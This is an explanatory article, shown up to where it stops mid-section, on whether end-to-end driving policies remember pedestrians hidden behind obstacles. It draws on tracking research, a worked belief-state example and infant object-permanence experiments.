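# Do end-to-end learned policies keep track of agents they can no longer see?

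## What it means to keep track of an agent out of sight

A self-driving car approaches a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian on the pavement walks behind the van, and for the next few seconds the car's cameras, lidar and radar can't detect her. She may step into the road just as the car arrives. A careful human driver who saw her go behind the van would allow for that. The car's software can do so only if it still represents her internally after the sensors lose her, and only if that representation affects its braking.

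Psychologists use the term object permanence for treating hidden things as still existing, and have developed ways to test infants for it. Engineers speak of occlusion when one thing blocks the view of another, and of full occlusion when no sensor evidence of the hidden thing remains. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of the actors labelled in nuScenes, a widely used set of urban driving recordings, were fully unobservable at any given moment. Among hidden things, the hard cases are agents, meaning people, animals and vehicles that move by themselves and so may not stay where the car last detected them.

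### Policies and how they carry the past

A policy is the function that turns what a machine has observed into its next action or planned path. For a car, the observations are camera images, the current speed, the route, and often lidar and radar data. The output is a steering and pedal command, or a short path that a simple controller follows.

Engineers traditionally built self-driving systems from separate modules. In the usual pipeline, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, a perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and velocities, a planning module computes a safe trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. To find out whether such a car is still tracking a pedestrian it can no longer see, one can check its list of tracked objects.

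Engineers train an end-to-end learned policy as one network, from sensor data to action. The idea is older than modern deep learning. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to UniAD, a 2023 design that arranges detection, tracking, prediction and planning around the final plan. They count both as end-to-end because training optimises the whole system for driving, though the network may also produce detected objects or maps along the way. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls designs like UniAD "modular end-to-end". UniAD has internal slots for agents, which a researcher could read out to look for the pedestrian. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such slots, so any trace of her could be anywhere in its internal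 activity, and there may be none.

Neither definition specifies how much of the past the network receives. In the simplest case, it receives none. SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, drives from one camera image, the current speed and a route hint. It is built on a vision-language model and won the 2024 challenge on CARLA, an open driving simulator.

A policy whose only inputs are the current image, speed and route cannot remember a pedestrian it no longer sees, however it is trained. Two drives can arrive at the same image of a parked van, at the same speed and on the same route, even though a woman walked behind the van two seconds earlier in only one of them. The policy receives the same inputs in both drives, so it produces the same output. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes the same point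 with a robot in an office building. A robot that acts only on its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same.

This argument has a small gap that matters for testing. If the policy braked while the woman was still in view, the car is now slower, and its speed reading acts as a one-number memory that carries a faint record of her into the next decision.

The next simplest design gives the network several recent frames at once. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) runs at 20 frames per second with a buffer of five frames, so it covers about a quarter of a second. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 3.6 seconds to pass a five-metre van, and by then the buffer has been completely replaced fourteen times. The loss is also abrupt, because no trace of her remains once the last frame that shows her drops out.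 The paper reports hours of driving without a collision, but on roads with no other traffic, where forgetting someone could not have caused one.

A recurrent network has no such cut-off. It keeps an internal state of fixed size and updates it at every frame, using the previous state and the new image. A trace of the pedestrian could survive in that state for a minute, or the next few images could overwrite it, depending on what training rewarded. A policy can also have a recurrent component without remembering earlier images. TransFuser++, a leading CARLA policy and the baseline in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), contains a gated recurrent unit, a standard memory component. But the unit's state starts from the next route point, and the unit refines the planned path without carrying earlier camera images forward.

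Many recent designs pass object queries, vectors that each stand for one possible object, from frame to frame. *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced StreamPETR, a camera-based detector with a queue that stores 256 objects for each of the last four stored frames. Each update adds the objects with the highest classification scores and discards the oldest set. The pedestrian can have her own entry in this queue, but her place depends on her score, which comes from images and tends to fall once they stop showing her. Papais and colleagues criticize the whole family of designs because whether a query survives still depends largely on recent observations.

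The remaining option is attention over history. The network stores features from past frames and, at each step, retrieves those relevant to the present. It can recall information exactly within the stored window, but nothing from outside it. Computation grows with every frame kept, which is why Wang and colleagues preferred to pass object queries forward.

So most current designs can store information about an agent that is out of sight, but the architecture doesn't determine whether a trained network does so.

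### The belief state

An ideal memory, against which we can judge what a network keeps, would hold what Kaelbling and colleagues call a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything observed so far. Once a machine has a correctly computed belief state, no further detail about the past would help it choose better, so it doesn't need to store its past observations.

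Updating a belief state takes two steps. The predict step moves every possibility forward in time, according to how the world tends to change. The correct step multiplies each possibility by the probability of the new observation if that possibility were true, then rescales everything to sum to one. In symbols,

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the action just taken and $o$ the new observation. $T$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$. The sum is the predict step, and multiplying by $O$ is the correct step.

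To apply this to the van, we assume that it hides exactly five metres of pavement and that the woman walks at 1.4 metres per second. When she disappears, we assign a probability of 0.7 to her walking on, 0.2 to her stopping behind the van and 0.1 to her leaving unseen, perhaps through a doorway. We invented these numbers, but the calculation works the same way with others.

After two seconds the predict step has moved the walking woman 2.8 metres. The sensors detect nothing, as expected under all three possibilities, so the correct step leaves the probabilities unchanged. After four seconds, if she had kept walking, she would be 0.6 metres clear of the van and in plain view. The empty pavement therefore has probability zero under that possibility and probability one under the other two. Multiplying these by the current probabilities of the three possibilities gives 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing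 by their sum, 0.3, gives a probability of two thirds that she stopped and one third that she left.

| Possibility | At disappearance | 2 s, nothing seen | 4 s, nothing seen | 4 s, sensors miss 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Stopped behind the van | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Left unseen | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Seeing nothing is therefore evidence, which LeGrand and Ferrari (2020) call negative information in *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics*. Their rule for imperfect sensors multiplies the probability of each visible position by the chance that the sensor would have missed something there. The last column applies that rule with a one-in-twenty miss rate.

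The result depends on accounting for the van. Trackers, the programs that follow objects through a stream of sensor data, often keep a score for whether each target exists. *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) describes a tracker in which each missed observation multiplies the target's probability by $1-P_D$, where $P_D$ is the chance of detecting a target that is present. Suppose a tracker uses $P_D = 0.9$ everywhere, even behind the van. Five missed frames, a quarter of a second at 20 frames per second, then cut the odds that the woman exists by a factor of 100,000. If the tracker sets $P_D$ to zero behind the van, the odds stay the same.

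It also matters how the lost probability is redistributed. *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2013) gives a searching robot a different rule. When the robot fails to detect its target, the probability that the target is somewhere out of view stays fixed, and all the probability lost from the visible area goes to the target not being there at all. Under that rule, the woman at the van would have a 0.2 probability of having stopped and a 0.8 probability of having gone. This is a reasonable way to let a robot abandon a hopeless search, but a car using it would conclude that she had probably gone when, by the full Bayesian calculation, she is probably still standing behind the van.

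A simple fading memory also does badly here. Between two and four seconds, the chance that she is behind the van drops from 0.9 to 0.67, so some fading is right, but it becomes more than three times as likely that she has stopped there.

No end-to-end policy in ordinary use carries out this sum explicitly. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) states the realistic hope, which is that a network's internal vector can act as a surrogate for the belief state if it encodes the same information. Researchers can look for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. To probe for the hidden pedestrian, researchers would run the policy on many scenes, some with a woman behind the van and some without, record the activity, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new scenes, the activity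 contains the information. The groups have to match in everything else, because otherwise the probe may be detecting the van or a busy pavement.

### Five achievements

"Keeping track" bundles together five achievements that can come apart, and research on trackers has run into most of the gaps between them.

The least demanding form of keeping track is retaining that she exists. This requires something in the network to differ between the drive where she went behind the van and the drive where nobody did.

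Updating her position is harder, because the right answer changes while no new data about her arrives. Before learned trackers, the standard method was to assume that she kept moving at her last known velocity. Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, tried to train a network to do this instead. Their tracker, PermaTrack, keeps a recurrent map of the scene, and they trained it partly on synthetic video, where the simulator can supply the true position of everything hidden. The true positions worked poorly as training targets because a network can't always predict them from what it has seen. In one of their clips, a woman walks behind a bus stop and then stops, with no sign beforehand that she will. They therefore replaced the true hidden positions with made-up ones that continue at the last observed velocity, and PermaTrack learned to move all hidden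 people that way.

A car needs to track identity to know whether someone is still hidden. Suppose someone comes out from behind the far end of the van after four seconds. If it is the woman who went in, the space behind the van is probably empty. If it is someone else, she is still unaccounted for, and a policy that cannot tell the two people apart will stop tracking her. PermaTrack uses its estimates for hidden people to give a reappearing person the same label as before. It leaves those estimates out of its output, where a benchmark would count them as errors.

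The fourth achievement is representing uncertainty, because a single best guess is not enough. Kaelbling and colleagues considered storing only the most probable state but rejected the idea, because a machine that does not represent its uncertainty cannot decide to slow down and look. At four seconds, a policy that stored only the best guess would represent the woman as stopped and omit the one-in-three chance that she has gone.

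The successor to PermaTrack partly achieved this. In *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory*, Tokmakov, Jabri and colleagues (2022) used no labels for hidden positions. They put a probability of one on an object's visible starting position and let it spread across the image from frame to frame, with the network's memory setting the transition probabilities. Training scored the distribution only in frames where the object was visible, so while the object was hidden the probability could take any path that ended where the object reappeared. The result is a map of where the object may be, which can represent several hypotheses at once. The method outperformed PermaTrack on both synthetic and real video.

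However, the training rule never scores the network again on someone who is still behind the bus stop when the clip ends, so the network learns nothing from her time out of view. It learns about hidden people only from those who came out. After four seconds at the van, the woman may still be there or may have left.

The fifth achievement is acting on all this, which trackers do not attempt because they do not drive. A policy can fail at this even if it represents the scene well internally. Renz and colleagues give an example from driving models that answer questions about the road. Such a model may report a visible red light in words while its driving output accelerates. A policy could similarly have information about the woman behind the van and not use it, and that failure would be harder to notice.

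### Persistence and anticipation

The woman in this example was in the car's view before she was hidden. Persistence means continuing to represent her. Anticipation means allowing for someone who could be behind the van but has never been in view. A driver needs both, and they can look the same from outside because either may lead the driver to ease off the accelerator.

Anticipation can work from a single frame because it draws on general knowledge of streets, for example that people step out from behind vans, more often near a school. Persistence needs earlier observations of this particular woman, which a single frame does not contain.

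PermaTrack's training shows that tracking a hidden object can differ sharply from allowing for one that has never been seen. Tokmakov and colleagues began to train the tracker on a hidden object only after it had been visible for two frames, the minimum for estimating a position and a velocity. When they also trained it on objects that had not yet appeared, such as a car hidden in front of a truck for a whole clip, the tracker got worse. Those labels are noise for a tracker because it cannot locate something that has left no evidence. A self-driving car, however, can slow down for an unseen person without identifying or locating them.

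A belief state combines anticipation and persistence in one distribution. Suppose that one parked van in fifty on this street has somebody behind it (again an invented figure). A policy with perfect anticipation and no memory would assign a probability of 0.02 to somebody being behind the van, whatever it had observed before. In the worked example, the correct probability after four seconds is 0.67. Persistence accounts for the difference, and we can measure it only by comparing a minimal pair, meaning two test scenes that are identical except for the fact under test, here whether she walked behind the van.

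Simulator training can blur the line between keeping track of an agent seen earlier and allowing for one never seen. Many CARLA policies learn by copying a rule-based expert program with access to the simulator's full state. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such an expert reacts to occluded actors. The network therefore learns from examples of braking beside a van with no visible cause, and the hidden pedestrian may have been in view earlier in some of these examples but not in others.

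### A formal condition and some hard cases

Papais and colleagues offer the most explicit definition of permanence for end-to-end driving. In set notation, let $V_t$ be the agents that are observable at time $t$, and let $K_t$ be the agents for which the model maintains a representation at that time. The model satisfies permanence if, at every time $t$,

$$\Big(\bigcup_{s<t} V_s\Big) \setminus V_t \;\subseteq\; K_t .$$

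In words, a policy must keep representing an agent it has observed while that agent is unobservable. Because the union is over earlier times $s$, the condition covers only persistence, not anticipation. The policy that Papais and colleagues built on failed this condition, scoring zero at detecting unobservable agents before they modified it.

The condition covers the first of the five achievements and leaves most of the others open. The representation has to correspond to the hidden woman, but it can place her at the wrong end of the van and still count. It also need not express any uncertainty. BeyondSight updates its object queries in a predict-and-correct fashion, but describes the results as learned representations "rather than calibrated probability distributions". The condition also doesn't require the planner to use the representation.

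Read literally, it also sets no time limit, so a car would have to go on representing every cyclist it had ever passed. In a belief state, the probability that the cyclist is still there falls gradually. BeyondSight drops hypotheses when their confidence gets too low, but still reports more false persistence as occlusions grow longer.

In this measurement, an agent counts as observable if at least one lidar or radar return lands on it. BeyondSight drives from cameras, so a distant pedestrian in plain view of them could count as unobservable.

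A policy that slows beside every parked van is not keeping track of anyone, because it slows by the same amount in both scenes of the minimal pair. It may well be a safe driver, and it could do better on a crash statistic than a policy with an excellent memory.

Another policy keeps the woman in its internal map but leaves her at the spot where she vanished. Designs that carry a bird's-eye-view map forward are prone to this. They shift the old map to account for the motion of the ego vehicle, the one that the policy controls, but Wang and colleagues object that this ignores the movement of everything else. Such a policy fully meets the formal condition. Yet after three and a half seconds, it is still driving as if she were at the near end of the van, while the woman, if she kept walking, is 4.9 metres further on and about to emerge. The policy is right in the one case in five where she stopped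 at once, so a test in which the hidden person stands still would not expose the error.

A harder case is a policy that steers and sets its speed as if the pavement had always been empty, even though a probe can easily find the hidden pedestrian in its internal activity. Before concluding that the policy fails to use this information, one has to check that she mattered to the driving decision. If the van hiding her is on the far side of a wide road, a good driver would not react either, so an unchanged path is not evidence against the policy.

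The speed leak causes the opposite error by making a policy without memory appear to have one. A single-frame policy brakes when the woman is in view, and a second later the car is still moving more slowly than it would have been on an empty street. The policy's behaviour therefore differs between the two scenes of the pair. To rule this out, a tester has to match the car's speed and position in both scenes when the comparison begins.

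### Why agents are harder than objects

For a hidden bicycle chained to a railing, the predict step only has to copy the last position. For a rolling ball, it needs a little physics. For a person, it depends on what she wants and on things the car has no access to, such as a phone call or the sound of the car itself. She can stop, turn back or change her mind without the sensors detecting it. The area where she might be also grows quickly. At 1.4 metres per second, she can move up to 5.6 metres in any open direction in four seconds.

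Papais and colleagues give some idea of the size of the difference in a check of their own labels. They hid parts of tracks whose true course they knew, reconstructed those parts with motion models, and measured the error. The error averaged 0.07 metres for movable objects, 0.37 metres for pedestrians and 0.73 metres for vehicles. It grew with time out of view, from 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds to 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. These averages somewhat understate the difficulty for a car on the road, because they include parked cars and people standing still, and because some of the reconstructions could use the position where the agent reappeared, which a car cannot know while the agent is still hidden.

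Both ways of making labels for hidden agents favour predictable motion. PermaTrack's made-up positions assume constant velocity, on the grounds that this is the only deterministic assumption a person or a network can make. BeyondSight's labels assume roughly continuous motion, and the paper excludes sudden stops, turns and changes of intent behind an obstacle from its scope. But at the van, after four seconds with nobody in view, the hidden agent has most likely stopped.

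## How infants are tested for beliefs about hidden objects and people

We cannot ask a driving policy whether it believes a woman is still behind a van. Psychologists have the same problem with infants, so they devised a test based on the infant's reaction to an event. Researchers later adapted the test for video models, replacing the infant's reaction with a measure of how far the event departs from what the network predicted.

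In the older test, infants had to search for a hidden object. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys under cloths and found that infants younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth, even when they could perform each of the movements involved. He concluded that a toy out of sight no longer existed for them. But retrieving the toy takes two coordinated actions, and Piaget's own work showed that infants also begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months. A younger infant might know where the toy is but be unable to plan how to get it. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) therefore measured how long infants looked, which requires no such planning.

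### The rotating screen

Their method became known as violation of expectation. Researchers show infants possible and impossible events and check whether the impossible ones draw a stronger reaction. For this experiment, they tested 21 infants, with an average age of 5 months and 12 days, using a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage.

Each infant first watched the screen swing like a drawbridge through 180 degrees and back, with nothing behind it. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The experimenters repeated the event until looking time over three consecutive trials had dropped to half its starting level, which took about seven trials. This phase is called habituation. Some studies instead use a fixed number of trials and call the phase familiarisation.

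The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen, in plain view while the screen lay flat, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone, then came back to reveal the box in the same place. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch to a second, identical screen with nothing behind it.

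The impossible event repeats the 180-degree swing that the infant has already grown bored with, while the possible event shows a new 120-degree swing. An infant who has lost track of the box should therefore look longer at the possible event. Only an infant who still represents the box, and expects one solid object to stop another, has a reason to look longer at the impossible one.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first. If they had no preference, a difference this large would occur about four times in 10,000. The observers who timed the looking could not see the stage and did not know the order of events. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

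To check whether infants just enjoy a bigger swing, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 more infants with the box off to one side, where both swings were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

The screen took about three seconds to reach the box after hiding it, so the infants had to remember where the box was for at least that long. This is slightly less time than the woman takes to walk past the van. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) later found the same preference in 4½-month-olds and in 3½-month-olds who habituated quickly.

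### Hidden movement and hidden numbers

In a 1986 study, Baillargeon had infants of six and eight months watch a toy car roll down a ramp, pass behind a screen and come out on the other side. Before the test runs, she raised the screen to show a stationary box, either behind the car's track or on it, then lowered the screen. The car emerged as usual in both cases, but the infants looked longer when the box had been on the track. To react this way, an infant has to represent where the hidden box is and which way the hidden car is going.

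An infant could know the car's path without knowing where the car is at each moment. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) moved objects behind a wide screen and varied how long the objects stayed hidden, so that the delay either matched their visible speed or did not. They found no evidence that infants inferred a second object when the delay did not match. These infants apparently did not make the constant-velocity assumption that is built into the tracker PermaTrack.

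*Addition and subtraction by human infants* (Wynn, 1992) tested whether infants update their representation of what is behind a screen when an object is added or removed. Infants in the addition group saw one doll on a stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to show either two dolls or only one, in which case an experimenter had secretly removed the other through a trapdoor. The subtraction group started with two dolls and saw a hand take one away. The addition group never saw the two dolls together before the screen dropped, so to expect two, they would have to combine the doll they remembered with the one added later.

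Wynn's first experiment had 32 infants, aged five months on average and split evenly between the addition and subtraction groups. The subtraction group looked for 13.7 seconds at the wrong outcome and 10.5 seconds at the right one. The addition group looked for 13.4 and 12.8 seconds, a difference of about half a second. The significant result Wynn reported was the contrast between the groups. In a smaller repeat with 16 infants, the addition group's preference for the wrong outcome grew to 2.6 seconds. In a third experiment, 16 infants aged about four and a half months saw one doll added to another, and then either two or three dolls revealed. The infants looked for 11.9 seconds at three dolls and 10.0 seconds at two.

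Wynn kept 64 infants across the three experiments and excluded 36. Sixteen became fussy or sleepy, one was a statistical outlier, and 19 had looked at one number of dolls over ten seconds longer than the other before the test began. She reports that the pattern holds without the ten-second rule. FORRT's *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat by another team, which succeeded in 1995.

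### When the hidden thing is a person

Boxes and dolls stay where someone puts them, so experiments that hide them provide little evidence about tracking a pedestrian, who can move while hidden. Fewer experiments have hidden a person, and their results are harder to interpret.

In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) had an unseen experimenter throw a beanbag over a low wall and onto a stage. Once infants had watched this several times, a bare arm reached onto the stage after the beanbag landed, from either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side. Of 20 twelve-month-olds, 16 looked longer when the arm came from the opposite side, as if they expected the thrower to be where the beanbag started. Forty ten-month-olds showed the same preference.

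In one control, a toy train rolled in instead of the arm, and the side it came from made no difference, so the infants had not simply learned that moving things come from the left. In another, the flying object was a furry puppet that the infants had already watched jump by itself and that therefore needed no thrower. The side of the arm made no reliable difference there either. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, puts the age range for this inference at seven to ten months.

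The infants had never seen the thrower, so this is not persistence. It is also more than the allowance a driver makes for someone hidden behind any parked van, because the beanbag is evidence that somebody is there and of which side they are on. A ball rolling out from between two parked cars is the same kind of evidence.

*Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?* (Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn, 2004) examines whether infants treat hidden people as they treat hidden objects. It uses a test from Spelke and colleagues with two narrow screens separated by a gap. If an object goes behind one screen and an identical one comes out from behind the other, but nothing crosses the gap, there must be two objects. Five-month-olds drew this conclusion about blocks, and looked longer when the stage turned out to hold only one. After watching a person do the same on video, they looked equally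 long at one person and at two.

Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn concluded that young infants do not readily treat people as material objects, but they also warned that a null result should be interpreted cautiously. A published reply, *Is an infant a people person?*, raised a similar objection. Infants who look equally long at two outcomes may have no expectation, or may have one that the test did not detect.

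Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, used a more direct violation. A toy train or a human hand slid behind a panel and came out on the far side, although a wall behind the panel sometimes blocked the way completely. The infants looked over three seconds longer when the wall was in the way, for both the hand and the train. The experiment cannot show that they treated the two exactly alike, because the estimate of the difference between the two effects was too imprecise. It was 0.4 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4.2 to 5.0, which includes differences larger than the effect itself.

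Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey suggest how to reconcile the two findings. Infants may know that people cannot vanish and rematerialise, but accept that they can take unseen routes, such as walking round an obstacle or leaving by one door and returning by another. In Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey's own experiment, the hand had no way round the wall.

In any test with a hidden pedestrian, if the scene lets her walk unseen to the unexpected place where she reappears, a weak reaction doesn't show that the policy has lost track of her, because her reappearance there is possible.

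People may also be easier for infants to tell apart than objects. In *Social Engagement Leads Infants to Represent People as Individuals*, Woo, Peng and colleagues ran two experiments with 86 infants aged seven to ten months. Classic studies found that infants this age do not use an object's appearance to keep it distinct from another. The infants did represent people as individuals when those people engaged with them socially, which a pedestrian glimpsed from a car does not do.

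The table gives the looking times from these experiments. The last two rows are controls in which neither event breaks a rule, so their columns compare the opposite side with the same side.

| What the infants saw | Age | Infants | Looking at the odd event | Looking at the ordinary event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doll plus one, leaving one or two | 5 months | 16 | 13.4 s | 12.8 s |
| Two dolls minus one, leaving two or one | 5 months | 16 | 13.7 s | 10.5 s |
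| One doll plus one, leaving three or two | 4½ months | 16 | 11.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Train passing through or beside a wall | 5 months | 18 | 12.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Hand passing through or beside a wall | 5 months | 16 | 11.7 s | 8.5 s |
| Beanbag, then arm from opposite or same side | 12 months | 20 | 8.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Beanbag, then arm from opposite or same side | 10 months | 40 | 10.5 s | 8.4 s |
| Control: beanbag, then train | 12 months | 20 | 7.7 s | 7.6 s |
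| Control: self-moving puppet, then arm | 12 months | 16 | 12.1 s | 14.5 s |

### From longer looking to belief

These differences in looking time are mostly two or three seconds. Inferring a belief about a hidden box from them requires four assumptions, all of which critics have disputed: that infants reliably look longer at impossible events, that they do so because the events are impossible rather than because of their appearance, that longer looking means a failed expectation, and that the expectation came from representing the hidden box.

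The small samples in these studies raise doubts about their reliability. The best large-scale check is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), which pools 76 studies and 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked 2.1 seconds (about 25%) longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a standardised effect of 0.29. Of the 76 studies, 62 found a difference in that direction.

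One of the two tests for publication bias suggested that journals had favoured positive results. The strongest correction for this bias reduced the effect to 0.17, which is still clearly above zero. So the effect is real but small, and a single study with 16 infants is weak evidence. The published studies in the pool also date from 2005 or later, so the analysis tests the method more than the earlier experiments with the rotating screen and the dolls.

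The more serious dispute is about what the infants are reacting to. The rotating-screen design assumes that a bored infant prefers something new. But infants who have not finished taking in an event sometimes prefer to keep looking at it, and in this experiment the impossible event is also the familiar one. The same problem affects Wynn's first experiment. Infants in the addition group first see one doll and those in the subtraction group first see two, so the wrong outcome always matches the opening scene. As Carey (2002) reports in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, Cohen and Marks challenged Wynn partly on this ground. Wynn's third experiment is harder to explain this way because it starts with one doll and ends with two or three.

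Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested the idea on the rotating screen. They habituated each of 36 infants to a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at the block, or a full swing apparently through the block. They then showed every infant all three events, plus a short swing with no block. If infants look longer at events because they are impossible, they should look longer at the swing through the block whatever they have seen before. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for the new and the familiar explained the looking times. Cashon and Cohen made a similar argument that year from a study of eight-month-olds. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer had proposed in 1999 that infants like to watch more movement, and the longer first look at the full swing in the 1985 control gives that idea some support.

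Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, reports that Schöner and Thelen reproduced the rotating-screen results in 2006 with a simulation that has only activation and inhibition, and no concept of an object. The simulation also matched order effects that had puzzled the original researchers. Looking times alone therefore cannot rule out that infants work like the simulation, though the match doesn't establish that they do.

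Kunin and colleagues have the strongest general reply to the objection that infants look longer at unexpected events only because they look new. Within the same studies, they measured how much longer infants looked at something visually new and how much longer they looked at something unexpected. If the objection were right, the same factors should affect both reactions, but they did not. Infants who habituated faster looked longer at new sights but not at unexpected events, while older infants reacted less to unexpected events but no less to new sights.

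This makes it implausible that novelty explains all the results in the literature. Novelty could still explain any single experiment, and the rotating-screen experiment remains more open to dispute than its fame suggests.

Paulus, drawing on work by Tafreshi and colleagues, points out that a long look need not mean surprise, since people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and can be surprised without staring. The reaction may also depend on the setting. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites research in which infants smiled and laughed at odd but possible events that people acted out. However, infants also explore more after a violation, and Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, argue that they are looking for an explanation. This fits a failed expectation better than a preference for large movements.

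In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith criticized the last step, from expectation to knowledge of a hidden object, as "rich interpretation". According to Paulus, Haith wanted researchers to rule out every perceptual explanation before crediting infants with concepts. Paulus goes further and would drop the method altogether, because infants show few of the supposed abilities in daily life, and children several years older sometimes fail when the test requires an answer or a search. Defenders can reply that those tests are too demanding, but Paulus asks what result could then count against their view.

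Stahl and Kibbe (2022) replied to Paulus that the method has been used in thousands of studies across many areas of early cognition. Wide use doesn't validate a method, but it does mean that one bad design can't discredit the whole literature. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) wrote the fullest defence, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. They review the criticisms and rebuttals, and ask readers to stay critical without dismissing five decades of results in advance. In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) qualify the claim being defended, saying that longer looking reveals an expectation only "with appropriate controls".

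Much of this argument is about whether infants have a concept of an object. A test of a driving policy doesn't have to settle that question. If the policy reacts differently to the two scenes of a minimal pair, it has retained something about the woman, whether or not that counts as a belief.

### Where the eyes go before anything reappears

Looking time measures an infant's reaction after the event, whereas anticipatory eye movements occur while the object is still hidden, so the appearance of the outcome cannot affect them. In 1971, Bower and colleagues reported that when an object stopped behind a screen, two-month-olds looked towards the part of its path it would have reached had it kept moving.

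Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman doubted that infants remember a hidden ball just because they look to where it will reappear. Eyes that are already following a ball may carry on in the same direction without any memory of it. Similarly, a car may still be slow from earlier braking even if its driving policy has not kept track of an agent that is now hidden. Anticipation is better evidence of memory when the right place to look is not simply further along the same line.

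Modern eye trackers record where an infant looks from moment to moment, and Paulus recommends them over total looking time. The two measures don't always agree. Looking-time studies suggest that six-month-olds who see an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys expect it to reach for the same toy after the toys swap places. But a 2020 replication across several laboratories, co-written by Paulus, found that infants' anticipatory looks followed the old path rather than the old goal. If the eye-movement result is right, infants predict an agent's movement from its earlier path, with little regard for its goal.

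### Why looking comes before reaching

Infants appear to know about hidden things months before they search for them. They first show signs of this knowledge at three to five months, in violation-of-expectation studies (Shinskey and Munakata, 2003). They begin to reach reliably for an object in a darkened room at about five to seven months, and Piaget's infants lifted a cloth to find a hidden object only at about nine months.

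Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman attributed infants' failures in search tasks to difficulty with planning. They thought forgetting was an unlikely cause because the infants in their study had remembered the box for at least three seconds, and perhaps for as long as ten, and few search tasks require infants to remember an object for longer. The results from tests in the dark fit this explanation, since infants can grasp the toy without first removing a cloth.

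In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata and colleagues tested the planning account. They trained seven-month-olds in the actions needed to retrieve a toy, then compared their attempts to retrieve visible and hidden toys. The infants could perform the actions but still tried to retrieve visible toys more often than hidden ones, so difficulty with planning could not fully explain the difference.

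They proposed instead that memory for a hidden object varies in strength, and that different responses need different strengths. A weak memory may be enough to make an infant look longer at a screen that seems to pass through a box, while reaching needs a stronger one. They built simulated networks that gradually learned to represent hidden objects, and showed how such a network could succeed on one task and fail on another without ever acquiring an all-or-nothing rule that objects persist. The account can also explain the reaching in the dark, because a dark room has no visible cloth to compete with a weak memory of the toy.

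Attributing an infant's failure to reach to a weak memory is circular if that failure is the only evidence that the memory is weak. The account needs an independent way to weaken the memory, such as a longer delay. Johnson, Bremner and colleagues (2003), in *Infants' Perception of Object Trajectories*, varied how long a moving object stayed out of sight. Four-month-olds responded as though its path was continuous when the gap was short, but not when it was longer. By six months, the response was more robust. These results would be expected if the memory fades with time and strengthens with age, but an infant who can fill in only short gaps in a path would behave the same way. Spelke (2001) judged that, despite intensive study, nobody had definitively answered how babies represent an object that moves completely out of view.

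Graded memory could also explain why a probe finds a trace of the hidden woman in a driving policy that doesn't brake for her. The trace might be strong enough to detect but too weak to affect braking. Training that strengthened it might then be enough to make the car slow down, without any change to how the policy plans.

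## Scoring surprise in video models

Many video models predict what comes next, and researchers can measure the error in each prediction. They call this error surprise and compare it between possible and impossible clips. The method suits a world model, which is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. It doesn't apply directly to a policy that outputs only a steering command, because there is no prediction to score.

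### From looking time to a number

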